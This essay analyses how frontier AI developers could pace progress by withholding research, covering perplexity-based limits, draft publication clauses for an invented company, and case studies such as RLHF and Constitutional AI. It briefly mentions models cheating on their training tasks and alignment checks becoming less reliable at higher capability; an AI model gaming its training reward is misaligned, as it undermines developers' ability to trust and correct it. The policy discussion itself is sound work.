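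In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He concedes that being the leading company "accelerates the field", a drawback he weighs against the leader's greater influence over safety practices. He mentions publication only as a benefit, writing that other companies can adopt safety innovations once someone has published them.

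That is as true of capabilities research as it is of safety innovations. The omission is more awkward because he wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, and published methods weaken the chip controls he relies on to hold back China.

An agreement among the leading companies to withhold methods would especially benefit whichever company is ahead, because secrecy would preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. The companies might also hesitate for legal reasons. Lawfare argues that real and perceived uncertainty about US competition law already discourages frontier developers from working together on safety. A pact to keep research from smaller rivals could look even more like collusion than a pact to pause. This is one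 reason why Amodei's remark that some forms of coordination need government support also applies to agreements to withhold papers.

### Perplexity as a common measure

Amodei's proposal leaves open how to measure progress. Pachocki (2026) regards most AI techniques as ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict text. His paper *Perplexity and Intelligence* therefore suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a network predicts text it has not seen in training.

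Suppose the text contains N tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of their negative logarithms:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

The perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

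OpenAI measured its base models (models before post-training) on a set of its own internal source code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the log-perplexities and their effects shown in the table. The third column converts these figures, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that came with it, according to Pachocki |
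|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | under 0.80 | under 2.2 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

Pachocki said that soon after OpenAI switched to the model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and suspects nobody is testing for them yet. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, he also expects today's methods of checking models' alignment to become less reliable in that range.

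Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on how to test such models by the time they first use them, and to keep to common limits. He doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should begin (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

### What perplexity misses

The most immediate objection is that the figures depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so a model that splits the same text into more tokens gets a lower score without predicting the text any better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a common limit than they are.

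An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Two models predict a page of code equally well, and for each model the negative logarithms for the whole page add up to 800. The first model's tokenizer splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the second's splits it into 1,200. The first model's log-perplexity is therefore 800/1,000 = 0.80, well above the range that worries Pachocki, and the second's is 800/1,200 = 0.67, below that range.

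*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by multiplying a model's log-perplexity by its token count to recover the total, then dividing that total by a common token count. In the example, 1,200 × 0.67 gives 800, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.80 for both models. OpenAI staff answered Davidmanheim's objection similarly, saying that the company had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. Davidmanheim complained that people acting in good faith should not leave it to their competitors to explain why a rule needs adjusting.

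The same problem may affect OpenAI's series. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, the later models would look worse than they are, and the tokenizer change would partly explain the long flat stretch after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it measured on a small amount of text.

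Developers would also need a common test text, since OpenAI's rivals can't measure their models on its private code. And a better perplexity score does not guarantee a more accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity favours a model that becomes more confident only if its accuracy rises correspondingly. For example, two models might answer a series of questions that each have two possible answers. The cautious model is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 60%. The bolder model is right 90% of the time and gives those answers a probability of 99%, but when it is wrong, it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.1%. The bolder model is more accurate but has a worse log-perplexity, 0.70 compared with 0.59.

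Post-training is the most important gap in limits on capability. According to Cornelißen, one weakness Pachocki concedes is that reasoning at length makes models drastically more capable without lowering the base model's perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and keep improving its products for years.

Even so, perplexity has one important advantage over compute as a basis for limits. A developer that adopts a new, more efficient method for training base models moves closer to a perplexity limit but not to a compute cap. In a personal comment that Mowshowitz quotes, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus considers perplexity much better than compute alone because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency.

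### Publishing a method while under the limit

Under Pachocki's limit, developers would commit to "not crossing" a level of perplexity. A company crosses that level by training a model, regardless of what it publishes, so a developer could keep the commitment and still publish a method that helps others approach the limit.

How far one method would carry a reader depends on how low perplexity can go, which nobody knows. A standard scaling formula gives an idea:

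L = E + k / C^a

Here C is the developer's effective compute, E is the floor that no amount of compute can get below, and k and a are constants. To get from L₁ down to L₂, the developer must multiply its effective compute by

((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/a)

If a is 0.15, close to what the Chinchilla experiments imply for ordinary text, the effective compute needed to go from 0.76 to 0.70 depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of 0.4, it takes 3.4 times as much, and Tarnholt's published method, with its gain of 3, would cover nearly the whole distance. With a floor of 0.6, it takes about 23 times as much, and the method would cover only about a third of the distance on a logarithmic scale. So a single paper could bring a developer to the limit or make a modest difference, and outsiders can't yet tell which.

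Among developers that have accepted the limit, publishing a method does fairly little harm at first. They reach 0.70 sooner and then stop, so safety researchers lose some time before the limit takes effect. A developer outside the agreement doesn't have to stop. Suppose Tarnholt has a model at 0.70, finds a method that would take it to 0.66, and publishes the method instead of using it. A competitor that never joined can train the 0.66 model, and the companies that joined will then come under pressure to abandon the limit.

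Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under the post by Davidmanheim, objects that a company can keep accumulating algorithmic progress while the models it trains are limited. If China then stole all of that progress, he warns, the pacing would probably end suddenly. He would rather limit AI research itself, ideally through caps on compute. Publication would spread these methods too, and researchers barred from training their next model would have more time and perhaps more reason to write papers. But if every developer knew the methods, no single company could suddenly pull far ahead when the limit was lifted.

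Post-training methods fall completely outside the limit. If a company published another recipe like DeepSeek's for R1, even the companies observing the limit could use it at once, and their models would become more capable with no change in perplexity. Pachocki says that the limits should also rest on "other measurements", and tests of finished models could detect the increase in capability, but only after the recipe had spread.

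### OpenAI's release of its own measurements

Pachocki said that releasing the internal measurements in his essay "took some consideration", because they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. He judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

The figures are measurements, so a rival can't train a model from them. But competitors can learn from them that OpenAI's base models have been improving again since GPT-5.3, that its next internal model has a lower perplexity than GPT-6.2, and that major mathematical results appeared at around 0.76. Like a demonstration, the essay gives a company hesitating over a very expensive training run better evidence that lower perplexity brings valuable new abilities. OpenAI didn't publish its methods or the compute used for each model, so competitors can't work out how efficient those methods are.

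Pachocki mentions the harm to OpenAI's competitive position but does not discuss whether the figures might encourage others to move faster, a question that would have arisen under Anthropic's 2023 statement on capabilities research. The effect is probably small, given how much developers were already investing. Still, a publication that is generous to competitors can also do harm by speeding up the field, and a company that weighs only its own loss would miss this.

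The benefit depends on whether other companies publish their own figures. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, hopes they will, since perplexity is a natural basis for limits under many pacing schemes. Mowshowitz calls on Anthropic and Google to do so. He thinks the scores need not be comparable between companies at first, because the trend within each company's series of models is already informative. Publishing the scores would show outsiders the pace of progress without requiring companies to explain how they lowered their perplexity.

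## How a publication clause could be written

No commitment described so far contains a full publication clause, a provision that sets out which research a developer may publish, when, and who decides. Anthropic's 2023 sentence on capabilities research comes closest, but it has no procedure for applying it. Anyone drafting a fuller clause has to settle what it covers, what triggers it, and whether researchers may publish unless someone objects or only once someone approves. They also have to decide how to treat safety research, how long any delay can last, and how to handle appeals, records and expiry. Small AI safety organisations have tried some of these arrangements, and the US government has tried others in biology and nuclear physics.

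### What a clause covers and what triggers it

The simplest way to define the material is with a list. Conjecture, a London start-up that works on AI safety, gives five examples in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of information that staff should presume hazardous. Three are code, techniques and theories that help to train networks faster. The other two extend the policy beyond publications to hints and demonstrations. Staff must not let outsiders know that Conjecture has used a publicly available technique to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in doing so, because this would draw attention to the idea.

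*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a longer list. Its draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, would halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. Article VIII restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose training methods or sharply cut the compute they need. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on methods for training across scattered sites that inspectors can't monitor. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, is exempt if it doesn't advance general abilities.

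The treaty needs such a broad list because its other limits are on compute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and leave those below 10^22 unmonitored. Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years a developer could use 10^22 operations to train a model that once took 10^24, since 3^4.2 is about 100. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform that many operations in about a week. One company's clause doesn't have to support a global ban, so its list can be shorter.

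Staff can check a draft paper against a list of topics in minutes, but the list covers only what its writers thought of. One written in 2021 might well have omitted the kind of reinforcement learning behind o1. Researchers can also present a paper as work on a related topic that isn't listed. Scher and colleagues would let an international body redefine the categories as the field changes. A company could give itself the same power, but it could then remove a topic just when it wanted to publish on it, unless changes took effect only after public notice.

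American biosecurity policy covers dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause harm, for instance by making a virus more dangerous. In July 2026 the White House released a policy that replaces rules based on a limited list of pathogens with an assessment of what the research could lead to, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. This assessment can cover a dangerous idea that nobody had listed. But it depends on predicting harm, and a company that wants to publish may sincerely predict very little.

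For training methods, a firmer clause can cover any method whose compute-equivalent gain exceeds a stated threshold, whatever its topic. Researchers can evade such a clause by dividing their work. With a threshold of 2x, a team could publish three methods worth 1.5x each in separate papers, and a reader who combined them would gain up to 1.5³, or about 3.4x, though probably somewhat less because gains from different methods overlap. To prevent this, the clause could count related papers from the same year together.

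*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a set of recommendations from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and universities, also says that the more a paper contributes, the more its authors should discuss its consequences. Partnership on AI concedes that this could tempt researchers to play down their contribution. It also expects less discussion of consequences for work far from any application, such as a new version of gradient descent, the basic procedure for adjusting a network during training. That is sensible if the concern is misuse, but a clause about the pace of AI progress would have to require especially close scrutiny of such a paper.

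The clause also has to say when the review is triggered. Conjecture assigns each project a level of secrecy at the start, which protects the idea early but forces people to guess what the project will find. If the review waits for a finished paper, the reviewers have more to judge, but by then the researchers may have described the idea in talks and job interviews. The clause must define publishing too. Partnership on AI includes preprints, blog posts and open-source code in its definition. If Tarnholt's clause mentioned only papers, the company could still post the code for a paper it had withheld.

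### The default and the exception for safety research

The default applies whenever nobody makes a decision, which happens often in a busy company. US law on secret inventions includes both a default of secrecy and a default of publication, and Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out, until the government releases it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an inventor may normally publish, but an agency can order secrecy for a particular patent application.

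If researchers may publish unless someone objects, an important method will be published whenever the reviewers are slow or miss its significance. Requiring approval instead leaves harmless and useful work unpublished when nobody has time to approve it, and outsiders can't tell that neglect from restraint.

In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI announced that most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. An exemption for safety research would have left almost nothing to withhold, because nearly all of MIRI's research was aimed at safety.

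MIRI explained its caution about publishing with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound. This makes the result more trustworthy but no faster to compute, so MIRI could publish a safety idea of this sort without speeding up AI. Probability theory doesn't by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat, but it was central to the discovery of the methods that do. MIRI could not tell in advance which example its own ideas would resemble, and it concluded that it might have to delay publishing some of them for a very long time.

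A company faces the same problem with mixed-purpose research, which is done for safety but also makes models more capable or more useful. Exempting all of it would leave a large loophole, because almost any method has some safety benefit. Training that uses less compute, for example, leaves more for testing. Exempting none of it would suppress work that other developers need to make their own models safer. MIRI's demand for a specific benefit is a reasonable compromise, especially if the company must also ask whether a paper could provide that benefit without the full method.

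Partnership on AI suggests several ways to publish part of a risky paper, such as redacting sections, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. These methods work better for a complicated recipe than for a one-line rule like Chinchilla's. MIRI also kept the option of sharing a finding only with selected groups, including other safety researchers who work in private. This gets the finding to some of the people who need it, but a company sharing this way would choose the recipients and might favor its friends.

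### How long a delay lasts and when a clause expires

The best-known fixed delay is Google DeepMind's. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and now required several approvals before publication (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025).

The effect of an embargo depends on how soon others would have found the method anyway. If they would have found it T months after the company, immediate publication gives it to them T months early. Publication after D months gives it to them T − D months early, or no earlier if D is longer than T. A six-month embargo therefore cancels the whole effect of publishing a method that others would have found in four months. If they would have needed two years, the embargo removes only a quarter of the lead time. It still postpones the acceleration by six months,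 but a drafter mainly concerned with rare, important methods should make the delay longer for methods that bring larger gains.

An embargo's start date matters as much as its length. If a six-month embargo starts at the first successful experiment and the paper takes five months to write, publication is delayed by only one month. A later starting point, such as the day the paper is ready to submit, is harder to exploit.

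Most drafters would also want the delay to end once another developer publishes the same method, since withholding it longer would achieve little. If OpenAI had planned to publish o1's training method six months after previewing the model, the delay would have run until March 2025, but DeepSeek's paper would have ended it in January. This exception needs a strict test of whether the two methods are the same, or a company could use any vaguely similar paper as an excuse to publish early.

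A method may also leak during a long delay. Conjecture calculates that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or 21%. At a larger company, where 200 people know the secrets and each has a 99% chance of keeping them, it would be about 13%. The calculation assumes that people act independently, which isn't quite true, but it suggests that a company shouldn't count on keeping a widely used method secret for years.

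Either the secrecy of a withheld paper or the clause itself can expire. Conjecture planned to review its whole policy every quarter. The draft treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. It seems best for a company to set a date to reconsider each withheld paper, so that obsolete methods don't stay secret by default, and to keep the clause in force until the company publicly ends it. If the clause had a fixed end date, the company could wait until then and publish everything at once.

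### Who decides, who can appeal and what goes on record

MIRI's announcement of 2018 does not name anyone who approves a release. Conjecture did better and appointed a coordinator with access to every secret project, initially its chief executive, Connor Leahy. Any employee could ask to make a new project secret, and the burden was on the coordinator to show why not. Before a private project became public, all its members had to agree, and so did a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. (When Conjecture published the policy, it was still asking people to take on that role.)

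These rules make secrecy easier than publication. They also give a great deal of power to the coordinator, who decides whether a leak was intentional and therefore grounds for dismissal. A deputy judges the case if the coordinator is the suspect.

Partnership on AI recommends that conferences and journals assess risk separately from scientific merit, using experts from several fields. It warns them not to rely only on what authors write about the dangers of their own work, because that rewards authors who conceal those dangers. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the new US policy on biology also provides for independent, top-down assessments of risky projects. Independent assessment is harder for training methods, because the people best able to estimate a method's gain at large scale are usually its inventors, who also want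 to publish it. A second technical team inside the company could make the estimate, and someone outside the research division could decide whether to publish.

Appeals tend to favour publication. Partnership on AI recounts how a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended redacting parts of a bird flu study, then reversed itself after the scientists submitted a revised manuscript. The board may have been right both times. But authors have a strong reason to appeal against a refusal, while the people a publication might harm don't know that a decision is pending. A balanced clause would let a member of the company's safety team appeal against an approval, which would delay publication until someone senior had heard the appeal.

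Conjecture requires a document for each secret or private project that lists who knows about it and what they may tell others. It also asks staff to share such information by word of mouth and keep it out of writing where possible. That helps to prevent leaks but leaves little record for anyone who later wants to know why the company made a decision. A company that wants others to believe it followed its publication clause should write down its reasons for publishing papers as well as for withholding them, because otherwise its records will show only its cautious decisions.

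### How the existing rules have worked

There is little sign that any of these rules slowed AI progress, and for most of them nobody could tell whether they did. MIRI expected its policy to speed up its own research. Its researchers had reported that they thought more freely in closed retreats, where they didn't have to consider the dangers of an idea before mentioning it to a colleague. MIRI also expected substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and raising money would be harder, it would get less outside criticism, and other researchers would not benefit from its insights.

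Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main undisclosed project had "largely failed". Its executive director, Nate Soares, didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. The update doesn't list secrecy as a cause. But outsiders had never seen the work, so they couldn't have pointed out a flaw in the theory, and they could learn little from the failure. If the ideas didn't work, withholding them probably also did little to slow anyone down. MIRI continued to withhold most of its research by default.

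Conjecture hoped that other organisations would copy its policy or improve on it. Four months later, its *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reported plenty of verbal support but no other public commitment of the kind, and only one private one that Conjecture knew of. Meanwhile, other developers kept releasing more capable models. According to the same retrospective, Conjecture decided to publish its ordinary research faster and with less polish while keeping hazardous information secret, so a secrecy rule need not make a whole organisation secretive.

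Outsiders know about DeepMind's embargo through the Financial Times, which spoke to seven current and former scientists there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely instead of just delaying them, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models. It also held back studies in which Google's models performed worse, and others that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If these accounts are right, a review process meant to protect a competitive lead also protected the company's image. DeepMind broke no promise, because it had made no restraint commitment about papers. But a clause that simply lets managers withhold "sensitive"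 work would permit all of these restrictions.

The US policy on biology is only a few months old and replaced rules from 2024. It works mainly through federal funding. Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* explains that the policy bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and gives institutions that take federal life sciences funding certification, monitoring and reporting duties. Frontier AI companies mostly pay for their own research, so a government could not control it through funding. The draft treaty has never been in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

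### Three model clauses and two papers

The following clauses are illustrations, written for Tarnholt, the invented company. No real developer has adopted them. The first bans topics:

> Tarnholt will not publish research whose main subject is network architecture, pretraining algorithms, the selection of training data, or scaling rules. Tarnholt will announce any change to this list 90 days before the change takes effect.

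The next delays papers above a threshold:

> If a method has an estimated compute-equivalent gain of 2 or more over the best published method, at the scale of Tarnholt's largest training run of the past year, Tarnholt will not publish it for 12 months after the paper is ready. A team that did not develop the method will estimate the gain. The delay ends early if another developer publishes substantially the same method.

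The last requires only a review:

> Before Tarnholt publishes research on training general-purpose models, a reviewer from outside the research team will record how the paper is likely to affect other developers, what benefit it offers, and the reasons for the decision. The chief scientist will decide. Tarnholt will keep the record for five years.

Suppose Tarnholt has two papers ready. The first describes a better schedule for the learning rate, the setting that controls how far a network changes at each step of pretraining. Its compute-equivalent gain is 1.2, or about one month of progress at 9x a year. The large developers probably have something similar already.

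In the other paper, the safety team built a checker to stop models from cheating on their training tasks. It rewards each sound step of reasoning instead of only the final answer. Cheating fell by half, and the model also reached the same scores in mathematics and programming with a third of the training compute, equivalent to half a year of progress.

| Clause | Learning-rate paper (gain of 1.2) | Step-checking paper (gain of 3) |
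|---|---|---|
| Topic ban | Tarnholt withholds it | Tarnholt may publish it at once |
| Delay above a threshold | Tarnholt may publish it at once | Tarnholt waits 12 months, or until another developer publishes |
| Recorded review | Either, with reasons on file | Either, with reasons on file |

If the aim is to slow the frontier, the topic ban makes the wrong decision on both papers. It blocks a method worth a month of progress but allows the step-checking paper, whose method is worth half a year, because that paper is about safety and belongs to post-training. Tarnholt could add reinforcement learning to the list of banned topics, but that would also ban much alignment research, including work on RLHF.

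The threshold clause treats each paper according to its likely effect. But other developers have to wait up to a year for a technique that halves cheating, and in the meantime they may train models that cheat more than necessary. Tarnholt could reduce this harm by announcing the result without the method, though rivals would then learn that rewarding individual steps works.

The outcome also depends heavily on how the gain is estimated. Suppose the step-checker's gain was only 1.6 in small experiments, and the figure of 3 comes from extending the trend to Tarnholt's largest run. A team that wanted to publish could argue that the trend flattens just below 2. To guard against this, a clause could use the upper end of the plausible range, though this would delay some papers that turn out not to matter.

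The review clause doesn't dictate whether to publish, so it can't force a wrong decision. The chief scientist could publish the step-checking paper for its safety benefit or withhold it because of its effect on rivals, and either decision would comply. The clause requires someone to consider the effect before publication and put their name to the judgement. If the reviewer wrote that a method worth 3x would make no difference to competitors, they would have to justify that claim to anyone who read the file a year later.

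A combination would probably work better than any of the three alone. A short recorded review of every paper on training would take little time, and only the few methods above the threshold would then be delayed. The safety exception could allow early publication if the reviewer names a specific benefit that other developers need now and can't get from a partial version. Tarnholt would still have a lot of discretion over the step-checking paper, but it would have to explain its decision in writing.

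### Objections to having any clause

Published methods help outsiders check a company's claims. If Tarnholt announces that its new training halves cheating, academics can properly test the technique only if they know what Tarnholt did. A publication clause would prevent some of this checking, and DeepMind's reported practice shows that restrictions can extend to results that are merely embarrassing.

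To judge a model's danger, outsiders mostly need information about the model itself, such as its test results and failures. A publication clause can leave that information unrestricted and forbid companies from withholding results because they are unflattering. Where the method matters, the company can show it to a regulator in confidence, as the EU's AI Act already requires on request. Independent academics would still lose some information, and no wording of the clause can entirely prevent that.

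Withholding also concentrates knowledge in a few firms. Suppose the leading developer has ten times its rival's compute and finds a method that makes compute three times as effective. If it publishes the method and both use it, the gap stays tenfold. If it keeps the method secret, the gap in effective compute grows to thirtyfold until the rival catches up. An expiry date limits how long each secret lasts, but the gap may stay wide if the leader always has a newer method in reserve. Someone who fears concentrated power more than a fast race could reasonably prefer a short delay, or the recorded review alone.

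Academic staff may refuse to work under such rules, because papers are how they earn a reputation. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a Google researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. Partnership on AI notes that scientists also fear a rival will publish first while their own paper waits for review. Conjecture warns in its policy that secrecy takes an emotional toll, and that stressed or isolated employees are more likely to leak.

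Companies already hold papers back, and a clause could make this somewhat better for researchers. A known delay with written reasons is easier to accept than an unexplained refusal, and a dated record would let researchers show later that they had the idea first. Scientists have also accepted limits they helped to write. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Even so, some researchers would leave, which would hurt a company that depends on academic talent.

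If a competitor publishes the same method a month later, Tarnholt will have lost the credit and slowed the field by a month at most. This is a good objection to withholding small improvements that several groups are about to make, but a threshold would exempt most of those. It is a weaker objection to withholding an idea that nobody else is close to, since one company's silence can then make a real difference. Companies will often misjudge which case they are in because they can't see their competitors' unpublished work. A joint clause would help, though it would raise the same competition-law problems as other pacts between developers.

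Finally, a company may promise secrecy that it would have chosen anyway out of self-interest. DeepMind reportedly tightened its rules to keep its competitive edge, and outsiders know of no intention to restrain AI behind the change. Partnership on AI observes that legitimate caution about a paper is hard to distinguish from the protection of valuable intellectual property. This objection is mostly right for a company in the lead, which deserves little credit for promising to keep its best methods to itself.

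A promise not to publish research methods may suit a company at first, but if the company falls behind, it may want to publish to attract researchers or erode the leader's advantage. If the clause is part of the company's published safety framework, California could also penalise a breach. Other provisions would go against the company's commercial interests from the start, such as a duty to publish safety findings that competitors can use, or a ban on suppressing results that make its own models look bad. Accepting those as well would be better evidence of restraint than the secrecy itself, because the company would be giving up some of the ordinary commercial advantages of secrecy.

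## How single papers could be judged under a clause

A review clause leaves most papers on training to one person's judgement, so Tarnholt's reviewer needs more guidance than an instruction to consider the effects. Six questions would cover most of it:

1. What does the paper add to what is already public?
2. How large is the likely compute-equivalent gain in the biggest training runs, given as a range?
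3. Which developers lack the method, and which of those have the compute, data and staff to use it?
4. How long would those developers take to find the method themselves? (This is the lead time.)
5. What is the safety benefit, and who needs the details to obtain it?
6. Would a partial version keep most of that benefit? Tarnholt could publish the results without the recipe, wait, or share the paper only with selected researchers.

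If a paper adds nothing to public knowledge, the reviewer can approve it after the first question. A gain near 1 is less conclusive, because a paper can contain no training method and still help someone invent one.

How the idea arose gives some indication of the lead time. Other developers are probably close if two teams inside the company had the idea separately, or if it follows directly from a widely read paper. They may not be close if the company found it by chance after two years of looking elsewhere.

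The fifth question is difficult because the people who need the details for safety are often the competitors in the third question. A regulator can learn a lot from test results alone, but a developer that wants to make its own models safer needs the details of the method, which also give it the efficiency gain.

Mixed-purpose research is the hardest to review. In the real cases below, it helps to separate what a reviewer could have known at the time from what only became clear later.

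### RLHF before and after ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers have to put basic alignment methods into practice before they can make progress on harder ones. For example, debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, uses many of the same components as RLHF.

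He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought that imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially.

A critic in the comments disagreed sharply, arguing that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's launch set off a race between Google and Microsoft and added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how much the underlying models had improved. Once they had agreed on how broadly to define AI investment, he accepted that the launch might have raised it by 2 to 5%. But he estimated that the launch had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while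 the critic estimated 8 to 16.

Much of this dispute is about the second question, how much RLHF improves on the next best technique. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, on answers that human reviewers rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano called the difference between them modest. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which behaved aggressively towards users and, by an outsider's guess, had not gone through RLHF. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed other things between its two models and Microsoft may have trained its chatbot badly.

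They also disagreed about lead time. The critic said that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters a lot. That seems right, but it applies to harm as well as benefit, so a short lead time reduces both the acceleration and the safety benefit.

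A reviewer in 2017 could have known that RLHF trains a model to do what people want, and that companies can sell such models. They could also have known that most machine learning researchers thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, which suggested a long lead time. Nobody could have known that a chatbot trained this way would reach an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

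The benefit also looks smaller in hindsight. Christiano has said that he expected follow-up techniques such as debate to start working on much smaller models, and that he was off by about a factor of 100. The early start on RLHF therefore led to less safety research than he had hoped.

Publishing was reasonable given what was known in 2017. The benefit was specific, and researchers needed the details to build on the method. The case for publishing was weaker by the time OpenAI had refined the method enough to use it in products, so a company should review each paper separately instead of approving a whole line of research once.

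### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful answers. The model revises its own answers to follow a short list of written principles, then learns from an AI system's judgements of which answers follow those principles better.

Anthropic classed "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" as alignment research, and most of the paper's stated motives support that. They include using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, making the assistant less evasive, and making the principles behind its behaviour easier to see. The remaining motive is to save time, since a developer can change its aims without collecting new human labels.

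A reviewer could have seen at the time that Constitutional AI's reduced dependence on human feedback could speed up development. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic itself gave this as an early example of AI speeding up AI research. But the company counted the method as alignment work, so its practice of not publishing capabilities research did not apply.

Publishing the results without the detailed method would have hidden little, because the central idea can be stated in one sentence and a competent team could probably have worked out the rest.

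Two years later, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used the approach in its V3 model for tasks where no program can check the answer, with the model's own votes as feedback. This made the model significantly better in subjective evaluations. DeepSeek also considered the general approach very important for models that improve themselves.

DeepSeek might well have thought of using a model as its own judge in those two years without Anthropic's paper, so its use of the method does not show that the paper gave it a long head start. The paper also gave every developer a cheaper way to train models to refuse harmful requests. Careful reviewers would probably still have approved it, but they should have recorded faster development as a drawback. Under a rule that exempts all alignment work, the paper would have been approved without anyone recording that drawback.

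### What H3 and Hyena took from the induction heads paper

In 2022, Anthropic researchers published a paper on induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it then will follow it again. If "Tarn" was followed by "holt" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "holt" more likely the next time "Tarn" appears. The researchers argued that induction heads might account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from the text it is given.

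Other researchers were looking for a replacement for attention, the part of a transformer that compares every token with the ones before it, that would need less computation. The computation attention needs grows with the square of the text's length. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) examined why one family of possible replacements, state space models, predicted language less well than attention.

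In the first of two toy tasks, Fu and colleagues tested whether a model could recall which token came after a special marker earlier in a sequence. Guessing gives 5% accuracy. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space designs, which use less compute, scored 36% and 7%. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs could not reliably remember what followed a particular event or compare tokens across a sequence. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both, and it also scored 100%.

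"Hungry Hungry Hippos", the paper that introduced H3, credits Anthropic's paper with inspiring these tests and with the argument that such tasks matter for language models. It describes H3's design as loosely inspired by linear attention, a form of attention from 2020 that needs less computation. It cites a different source for the second task, recalling which value belongs to which key.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) came a few months later and generalised H3. It reported a model that matched a transformer while using 20% less training compute. This is a gain of 1/0.8, or 1.25x, worth a little over a month of progress at 9x a year. But the model had 335 million parameters, far too few to show whether the gain would hold at the frontier.

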